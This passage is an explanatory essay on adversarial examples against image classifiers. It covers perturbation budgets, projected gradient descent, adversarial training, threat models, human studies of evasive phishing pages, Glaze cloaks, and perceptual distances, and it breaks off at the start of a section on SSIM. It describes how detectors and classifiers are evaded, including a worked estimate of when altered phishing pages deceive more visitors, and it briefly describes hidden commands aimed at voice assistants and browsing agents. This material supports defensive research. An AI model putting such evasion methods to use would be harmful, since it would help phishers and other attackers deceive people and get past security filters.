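# Human perception and threat models in adversarial robustness

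## Adversarial examples and the human judgements in their definition

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It receives the picture as numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel at each pixel. Most of this research concerns neural networks, which use these numbers to compute a probability for every label and return the label with the highest one. A network's output also depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

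An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to label such inputs correctly. The correct label for an altered image is whatever a person would call it, so any claim that a model has mislabelled the image depends on a claim about human vision.

### The first finding and two definitions

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ (the difference between the original picture and its altered version) that would produce that label:

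$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \text{ and } x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within the legal range. They found such a perturbation for every sample and every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

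Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when they used perturbations found by their search, which were about a sixteenth as strong. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

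Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of the weights. The change in the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only $\varepsilon$, and even a thumbnail picture has thousands of inputs. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Researchers have since proposed several other causes, and the question is still open.

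Szegedy and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an input made by a small change to an original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred the definition by intent given above, which requires that an adversary supplied the input. A definition by small change needs an original for comparison, and an attacker who wears a disguise in front of a face-recognition camera provides none. The definition by intent covers the disguise, as well as a picture the attacker made from scratch. It is the better starting point because it treats the small change as one restriction that an attacker may or may not face. Which restrictions apply depends on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and of who or what may detect the attack.

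Most of the research nonetheless keeps to small changes. They have the great convenience that one can write them as a formula.

### Measuring the change

The usual formula turns the 2013 problem around. It fixes the size of the change in advance and lets the attacker do as much harm as possible within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible for a network with parameters $\theta$, a picture $x$ and its correct label $y$. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed. The expression $\|\delta\|_p$ is an Lp norm, a measure of size computed from pixel differences. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

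- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. It puts no limit on how many values change.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels each change a little.
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, by however much.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to eight levels each. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

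The choice of norm changes which pictures are allowed. CIFAR-10, the standard small test set, holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each picture is 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by eight levels, as the L∞ budget allows, gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5 for these pictures. But that L2 budget would let an attacker change a single colour value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids, so neither set of allowed pictures contains the other. Carlini and Wagner attacked networks under all three norms and acknowledged that no distance perfectly measures what people find similar.

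### Attacking, training and scoring

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for a damaging picture within the budget. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel value increased. For an L∞ budget, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original picture plus a random perturbation that lies within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
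3. Pull back any value that has strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from the original (this is the "projection"), then repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked training pictures with ten steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255. If a pixel value is already seven levels above its original, another upward step would take it to nine, so the projection returns it to eight. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

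To test whether this search is good enough to stand in for a determined attacker, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

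Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access does not know the internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Hiding the parameters gives limited protection, because the attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original model. It does make attacks less effective, though. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones.

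That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs generated against it as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack described above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of pictures using the model's current parameters, then updates the parameters on the results before moving to the next batch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

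Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures cut the error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also remarked that the procedure resembles asking a person to label new pictures, except that a rule replaces the person and copies the label from the nearest original. The method therefore assumes that the attack doesn't change the correct label. In the formula, $y$ stays the same for every $\delta$, and nobody checks the copied label.

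Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a strict definition in which an input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Checking every perturbation is infeasible for networks of useful size, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. The leaderboard's standard evaluation is AutoAttack, which runs three white-box attacks and one black-box attack in sequence.

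Progress by this measure has been real but slow. Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard's models in *VanillaBench* and reported that the most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best model not trained for robustness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, at least in the sense that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. This qualification deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is a claim about human perception and would ideally be tested on people.

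### Visibility and label preservation

The budget $\varepsilon$ is supposed to guarantee something about the human observer, and researchers have not agreed on what. Mądry and colleagues chose the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity. Croce and colleagues want every picture in the set to keep its true label. Salvatore and colleagues say that the limit often makes the change imperceptible. These statements run together two different judgements:

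- **Visibility** is whether a person can tell, under stated viewing conditions, that an image has been altered.
- **Label preservation** is whether people still assign the altered image to the original category.

Szegedy and colleagues merged the two judgements at the outset. They reasoned that imperceptible changes do not normally alter the class of a picture, so judging a change imperceptible would also settle whether the class stayed the same. This is sound for truly invisible changes, because if nobody can tell two pictures apart, even side by side, nobody can consistently give them different labels. But it justifies only very small budgets, and the converse does not hold, since a change that preserves the label may be obvious.

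Goodfellow and colleagues already used both standards in 2014. For photographs, they demonstrated the attack with a change of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and called it imperceptibly small. For handwritten digits, they allowed a change of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, reasoning that people can read such digits without difficulty. That reasoning implies that the digits keep their labels, but not that the change is imperceptible.

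In practice, an attacker can often make visible changes as long as they preserve the content. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. Real streamers crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but want the stream to succeed, so they don't mind if the match is still watchable. A defence that assumed invisible changes would guard against an attack that this streamer has no reason to attempt.

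The opposite case, in which an alteration changes the label without people noticing it, is harder to find. By the argument above, it cannot occur when people can compare the two pictures and find no difference, so it requires an observer who sees only the altered picture and has no reason to suspect it. The nearest evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack at 8/255 against their best adversarially trained network and asked people to classify pictures that had fooled it. In one example, the attack started from a horse, and people no longer agreed that it was one. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. The study was small and used CIFAR-10 thumbnails, and because the estimate concerns only the labels people gave, it does not show whether they also noticed the alteration. It is still evidence against label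 preservation, and a model that agreed with people on every one of the pictures that no longer fit their label would lose about ten points of robust accuracy.

The standard budget may therefore fail on both counts. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that an L∞ limit does not stop people from detecting a change, although with a suitable $\varepsilon$ the image keeps most of what identifies its original class. Vision science has tools to test experimentally whether a particular budget is suitable. In a forced-choice test, a participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial, for instance "cat" or "dog" after a brief glimpse of a picture. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects at some agreed rate, such as 75% of trials where guessing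 would give 50%.

Anyone defending an image classifier must make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the rest. They must first specify who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and which people, if any, will see the image. They then need a measure of distance between images that suits those people. They must also decide how to test whether observers notice a change and, separately, whether observers' answers change, because a result on one does not settle the other. They need all of this before they have a basis for choosing the perturbation budget. They then choose an attack and a training method that stay within that budget. Finally, they consider whether knowledge of biological vision can help them build the model or check that its answers vary with the same things as a person's.

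## Writing the threat model

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack on a classifier as a game between an attacker and a defender, and the threat model states its rules. The rules should describe a real system and give both players a chance, since we learn little from a game that one side always wins. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules. In these papers, the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in an Lp norm. They knew of no applied work that used these rules to try to secure a real system and also analysed the threats to that system.

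### The questions to settle

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Suppose a building has a face recognition camera at its entrance. If the camera checks for banned people, a banned person only needs the system to fail to match his face. If the door opens only for staff, an outsider has to be mistaken for someone on the staff list, which is harder. The threat model should also consider whether the attacker needs a labelling error at all, because a more robust classifier won't block an easier route to the same goal.

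A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. White-box and black-box access are the two extremes, and a query limit can make a black-box attacker much weaker. A social network might ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture, so a realistic attacker there would get very few tries.

Under the standard rules, the attacker starts from a random picture, but many attackers choose their own or make one from scratch. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message has fewer options than one who can send any advertisement. The attacker's tools also limit what they can change. Someone in front of a camera can wear make-up or a mask but can't set individual pixels.

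Who moves first can determine whether a defence works. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A defender who moves first needs a model that withstands attacks nobody has designed yet. Researchers wasted effort by not stating the order. Several groups proposed detectors for adversarial images that worked against existing attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these with attacks designed to evade detection. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adjusting, and a defence can be worth having even if it works only until the spammers adapt.

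For images, the threat model also has to include who will look at the input and what they want. The viewers of a pirated boxing match are the attacker's accomplices. If someone tries to get compromising pictures of another person past a social network's filter, the users who see the pictures are bystanders. A guard beside a face-recognition camera is the attacker's opponent. In phishing, the person who looks at the fake web page is the intended victim, whose password the page is meant to collect.

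When people look also matters. Some researchers have suggested that a driver might subtly alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. But people can review the photographs afterwards, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can contest it, so a misreading would mainly lead to a human check. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a method that also defeats the human reviewer.

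Finally, the defender needs to estimate how often attacks will occur, because robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this loss with the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the picture wrong. On Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, this attacker would succeed about thirteen times as often against the most robust model as against the best ordinary one.

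Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, put a different view in the same paper. For security, he argued, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and a designer should estimate the mix of inputs that the system will really face. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers. Write $a$ for accuracy on ordinary pictures and $r$ for accuracy on attacked ones. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall when

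$$p > \frac{a_{\text{ordinary}} - a_{\text{robust}}}{(a_{\text{ordinary}} - a_{\text{robust}}) + (r_{\text{robust}} - r_{\text{ordinary}})} .$$

If the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, Bunzel's figures give a break-even point of $0.059/(0.059+0.753)$, or about 7.3%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison between other models, with a break-even point of 7.1%. The calculation treats every error as equally serious and makes the generous assumption that attackers stay within the budget.

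### Five sets of permitted inputs

The rule about what the attacker may submit bears most directly on human vision. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five possibilities, which they call action spaces.

The tightest constraint on the attacker is the indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker is given a picture and may change it only in ways that no person can detect, even by comparing it with the original. They had no convincing scenario for this constraint.

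With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also receives a picture but may change it in any way that keeps the content. Pirate streamers and people who post compromising pictures to harass someone both work under this rule. "Content" can be much more specific than a class label. An altered picture might keep the label "woman", but it is useless to the harasser unless viewers can tell which woman it shows.

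Gilmer and colleagues tested how well the standard defence works under this rule. They used the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within that limit. When they altered only the background around each digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a stray line across the picture also worked, typically within six tries and without any knowledge of the network. The digit stayed readable in both cases. The background changes were so large that an $\varepsilon$ big enough to allow them would also have allowed pictures of other digits, so raising $\varepsilon$ cannot turn the standard rules into a rule about content.

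A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks real to a person. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that bars a group of people from an area. Guards patrol the entrances, but they don't know the barred people's faces and check only that visitors' faces are visible and that nobody behaves oddly. Any member of the group may try to enter, wearing any disguise that passes for an ordinary face.

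Content-constrained inputs need not look real, but they must have certain content or perform a certain function. A spam picture must deliver its advertisement. Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network can pick whichever one the filter misses. Malware also belongs in this category because it has to run and do its damage, though human perception may play no part.

In the loosest case, the attacker can use any input. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything, since nobody else is watching.

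### The missing case for invisible changes

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to keep their altered inputs indistinguishable from the originals, and could not find a compelling example. They accept that subtlety often helps, since it may let an attacker deny the attack more plausibly or continue for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can still make a visible one or start from a different picture.

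They examined the most popular counterexample, a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A subtle pattern takes expertise to design and may fail on the model the car uses. Cars also have to cope with signs that have blown over and pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them, so their designers must already plan for errors in sign detection.

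This argument is persuasive if the attacker wants a crash and doesn't care who notices, but less so if the attacker wants to fool only self-driving cars. A missing sign also endangers human drivers, one of whom will probably report it, while a sign that people still read as "stop" could stay up for months. Even so, the attacker only needs passers-by to see nothing worth reporting, and on many streets a few stickers or some graffiti would pass. This version of the stop-sign attack therefore requires a non-suspicious input, which is much easier to produce than an invisible change.

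Knocking the sign down is also not quite as certain to work as Gilmer and colleagues suggest. Self-driving cars may carry detailed maps, and Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that these do not always update at once. A car whose map still shows the sign might stop anyway, so the attacker has to defeat the whole car, not just its classifier.

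Vassilev and colleagues also measured what makes stop signs hard to detect. Working mostly in a driving simulator, they drove a car towards a sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five widely used object detectors on its camera view. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 while the car was still more than 25.55 metres away, the distance it needed to stop on a dry road. The first 972 scenarios combined weather and light with different degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used more severe weather and added obstacles, including graffiti and an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead a detector. Poor light from fog or a low sun impaired detection most. Obstructions delayed recognition, and performance dropped further when the weather was also bad.

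The results support the view that designers have plenty of ordinary interference to deal with before they turn to faint patterns. They are less informative about attackers, because the detectors were general-purpose models rather than a car maker's own system, and the experiment did not compare how hard each kind of interference would be to arrange. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, still illustrates the danger with small perturbations that make a car misread a stop sign.

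### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about what a sensible attacker would do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of actual attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

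They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain scores to about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found decades-old evasion techniques.

An empty search of an incident database is weak evidence. An undetected attack produces no report, and an operator who finds a misclassified picture may not know how it was made. A blurred logo looks much the same whether the phisher guessed or computed gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in the slides for their talk, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing data are positive evidence that simple methods often suffice, at least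 against that one detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the behaviour of real attackers and so adds no independent evidence.

Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers usually measure cost by counting queries to the model, and a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector shows how much that can miss. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on what they already knew about phishing, so the winners' low count may have taken many more hours of work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine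 learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Attackers also usually face more than a single model. In Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, an event passes through several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries. Deep learning is used mostly at the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer has trouble learning which change affected the verdict. A threat model that gives the attacker instant answers to thousands of queries would not fit this system.

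### What people notice on a phishing page

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive the visitor, but researchers who attacked phishing detectors had usually tested only the first step. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) also tested whether the pages deceived people. They built a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, then evaded it by altering pages in four ways: extra images in the footer, typing errors in the text, a password field that showed the password, and a new background image. They also included real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector.

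Each of 470 participants rated 15 screenshots, 7 of them legitimate, on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". The screenshots included ordinary phishing pages for half the participants and phishing pages that had evaded a detector for the other half.

| Type of page | Share of ratings that were correct |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86% and 88% in the two groups |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
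| Phishing with footer images, visible password or new background | 50–56% |
| Phishing with typing errors | 85% |
| Real phishing that got past a commercial detector | 63% |

In Yuan and colleagues' regression, the odds that a participant correctly judged a phishing page with typing errors were about 5.6 times those for an ordinary phishing page. The other three alterations made no significant difference, though they may still have had an effect. For the new background, the estimate is compatible with odds from about 30% lower to 23% higher.

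The size of the change in pixels was a poor guide to what people noticed. A new background alters far more of the picture than a misspelt word does, yet of the 89 comments the researchers coded for pages with a new background, only three mentioned the background. People often recognised these pages as phishing for unrelated reasons, such as an unexpected request to log in.

The result for real phishing pages is harder to interpret. People recognised them more often than ordinary ones, but they were different pages by different makers and covered only 8 of the study's 15 brands, so the evasive changes may not be the cause. The participants also knew the study was about phishing, and the researchers expected this to make them more alert than usual. Detection rates may well be lower for every type of page in an office or on a phone.

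The visitor has no original to compare with and may never have studied the real page, so the change does not need to be indistinguishable here. Participants even did slightly worse on brands whose sites they said they visited often.

### Cloaks and watched agents

Artists come closer to needing invisible changes than any attacker in Gilmer and colleagues' list. Image generators can learn to imitate an artist's style from samples. Glaze adds a perturbation, called a cloak, to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the style poorly. In threat-model terms, the artist is the attacker and the imitator's model is the target. The artist can't choose a more convenient starting picture, because this is the one that needs protection, and any visible change damages the artist's own work.

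*Glaze* (2023) surveyed 1,156 artists. Over 92% found the perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 88% wanted to use the tool. The survey shows that the person who makes the change values faintness for its own sake, which the standard rules assume and the stop sign fails to illustrate. The artists were judging whether the damage was acceptable, though, and an artist can see a faint texture and still be content to publish, so the results do not establish that the cloaks are invisible. The requirement is also a matter of degree, since an artist might accept a more visible cloak in return for better protection.

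Similar cloaks protect personal photographs from generators that can learn a face from a handful of pictures. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) limit the change with an L∞ budget, 4/255 in the examples they show, and treat noise within the budget as imperceptible. They object that some earlier cloaks can leave visible patterns, and add that a skilled imitator might study such a pattern to remove the cloak. A cloaked picture therefore has two kinds of viewer, an owner who wants it to look good and an imitator who is looking for flaws in it. The imitator has the advantage of moving second, because the owner can't alter copies of a picture once it is public, while the imitator can wait for a better model or a better method of cleaning them.

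When an AI agent acts on what it sees, its user may be another onlooker. For example, a user may watch the same screen as an assistant that operates a web browser from screenshots. In the closest scenario in Gilmer and colleagues' paper, an attacker plays an innocent-sounding recording that a voice assistant interprets as a command, for instance to buy something. They point out that the recording needs to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud.

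The same reasoning applies to pictures. An altered picture's appearance constrains the attacker only if the user sees the version that the model receives and has time to intervene. If the agent then visibly does something strange, that warns the user, however faint the change was. In some attacks, the picture's appearance doesn't constrain the attacker at all. For example, the survey by Li and colleagues includes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, so a user looking directly at the scene never sees the altered frames. A user who does see the altered picture has no original to compare it with, so the non-suspicious input rule applies again. Experiments are needed to find out what users consider suspicious, because the phishing results suggest that the size of the change is an unreliable guide.

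### Official vocabulary and the division of work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference vocabulary for threats of this kind, AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may aim to break a system's availability, violate its integrity (which includes making it give wrong answers), compromise privacy or, for generative systems, enable misuse.

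CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises NIST's scheme, which divides attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers into evasion, poisoning and privacy breaches. Attacks on generative systems include poisoning and prompt injection. Evasion means giving a trained model an input that it gets wrong, so most adversarial examples in the research literature are evasion attacks. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. A Glaze cloak is a poisoning attack by this definition, although it uses much the same mathematics as evasion. None of NIST's categories specifically covers the person who looks at the input, so a threat model for images also needs an entry for that person.

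No single profession can fill in all the entries. A security engineer knows who attacks the system, what they stand to gain and which other safeguards they must get past. A vision scientist is needed to establish what observers will notice, or what they will call the picture, given how long they look and why. The machine-learning researcher has to turn those answers into a set of pictures that a program can search, and then attack and train the model within that set. Mistakes tend to happen when one specialist passes requirements to another. For example, the engineer may say "the user mustn't notice" and the researcher may take this to mean a pixel-change limit of 8/255, without either asking the vision scientist whether users would notice a change of that size.

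Some research is joint work. Apruzzese and colleagues came from universities in Liechtenstein and London, and from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence. Their account of Facebook's spam filter provides the kind of evidence that university researchers find hard to get alone. Yuan and colleagues combined an attack on a detector with a controlled study of users. In work closer to vision science, Veerabadran and colleagues, a team from Google and universities, tested whether adversarial perturbations sway people's answers.

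### A threat model for a phishing detector

The commercial detector whose July 2022 data Apruzzese and colleagues studied can serve as a worked example. It relies on visual similarity, so it judges the same picture that the visitor sees. The entries on the attacker's knowledge and the order of moves are assumptions that the company would have to check.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Goal | The detector passes a fake login page, and the visitor then types in a password |
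| Knowledge | No access to the model's parameters; the phisher can learn, slowly, whether the company has blocked a page |
| Starting point | None is given; the phisher may copy the real page or design a new one |
| Permitted actions | Anything a browser can display, provided that the page still collects the password |
| Order of moves | The company deploys the detector, phishers adapt, the company retrains it, and the game repeats |
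| People who look | The visitor, who sees the page alone and usually has no reason for suspicion; an analyst, who looks for fraud but sees only pages with uncertain scores |

This is an evasion attack on a predictive system in NIST's terms. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the page is content-constrained, because it must collect the password, and it should also be non-suspicious to the visitor. An Lp budget doesn't apply here, since there is no original picture to measure a distance from.

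It is tempting to replace the budget with a rule that the page must look no more suspicious than ordinary phishing. But the phisher's real interest is in how many visitors end up deceived. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that page $x$ gets past the detector and $q(x)$ the share of visitors who recognise it as phishing. Out of all the visitors the phisher tries to reach, the share deceived is $b(x)\,(1-q(x))$. If pages cost about the same to make, an altered page is worth using when

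$$b(x)\,\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr) > b_0\,(1-q_0),$$

where $b_0$ and $q_0$ are the values for an ordinary phishing page. The commercial detector's miss rate is not public, so take the 2% of the detector that Yuan and colleagues built, along with their finding that people recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages. The right-hand side is then $0.02 \times 0.49$, or about 1%.

A phishing page full of typing errors deceives only 15% of the people who see it. But if it always gets past the detector, it deceives about fifteen times as many visitors as an ordinary phishing page, because the detector stops nearly all of the ordinary ones. An attacker still deceives more people with it than with an ordinary page as long as its chance of getting through is above roughly 6.5%. A threat model that excluded every page more suspicious than ordinary phishing would leave the company unprepared for this one.

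The resulting constraint on images is loose. Since $b(x)$ cannot exceed 1, the company can safely ignore only pages that deceive fewer than about one visitor in a hundred. Of the remaining pages, it should give priority to those with a high value of $b(x)\,(1-q(x))$, such as pages with a new background, which people recognised only about half the time. The figures for $q$ come from people who were on the alert for phishing, so the company would need to measure $q$ again with visitors who are not expecting a fake.

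## Choosing a distance between images

A threat model may require that viewers can still follow a boxing match, or that a visitor sees nothing suspicious. An attack program cannot ask a person to check this at every step, so it relies on a distance, a function that returns a small number when two images are alike. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) argue that human perception should set the attacker's limits. They ask only that the function representing perception give the same value whichever image comes first, treat an image as identical to itself, and be quick to compute.

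Agreement with people is much harder to achieve, partly because it depends on the question they are asked. Researchers who study distances often ask people which of two altered pictures looks more like the original, rather than whether they can see the change or whether the correct label stays the same. A distance that predicts one of these three judgements may predict the others badly.

### Why pixel norms are poor guides

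Image processing researchers faced this problem long before anyone attacked a neural network. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, say a fidelity measure should give a single score for how similar two signals are, usually assuming that one is a flawless original. The simplest such measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance between the two signals divided by the number of values. It ranks altered copies of a picture exactly as L2 does and has the same weakness, which is that two copies can have equal error even though the damage is obvious in one and hard to see in the other.

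The L∞ norm has a different justification. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that digital devices round brightness to whole levels, so they do not register changes below a certain size. The paper calls the choice of norm reasonable but arbitrary, since a person's impression of a change also depends on how many pixels it affects. The rounding argument also covers only changes smaller than about one level, while the standard budget allows changes of up to eight.

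Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. It is not necessary because some images that look like the original lie outside the budget, and it is not sufficient because some images within the budget look different from the original.

Two images can look alike even when the distance between them is large. Suppose a CIFAR-10-sized image is black on the left half and white on the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change by the full range. The L∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the standard budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, almost twenty times the customary 0.5. Few people would notice the shift unless they flicked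 back and forth between the two versions.

Real photographs have edges everywhere, so small shifts and rotations produce even larger distances. Sharif and colleagues measured two small photographs after slight shifts and rotations that made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83. Training a defence only on images within the usual distance budgets excludes such images.

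Handwritten digits provide a simple counterexample to sufficiency. Goodfellow (2018), in the slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST, the standard set of 28 by 28 pixel digits, for close pairs with different labels. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an L2 distance of only 3.21. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3, the usual L∞ budget for MNIST, moves it an L2 distance of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. An L2 budget large enough to allow that change would therefore also include some digits of another class.

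Sharif and colleagues tested the same point on 399 people in three online studies, one for each of the common norms. Separate groups labelled the original pictures, ordinary adversarial pictures, and pictures altered to mislead people as well as the network. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in a digit (some 31 pixels), people gave the original label only 3% of the time. But the researchers were looking for the worst pictures the norm permits, and an attacker who doesn't want to confuse people may never make pictures that do. They stress that ordinary attacks within the same limits may still be imperceptible.

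### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is the best-known attempt to do better without a neural network. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two patches $a$ and $b$. In the usual simplified form, which Hameed and György (2021) give in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, it has two factors:

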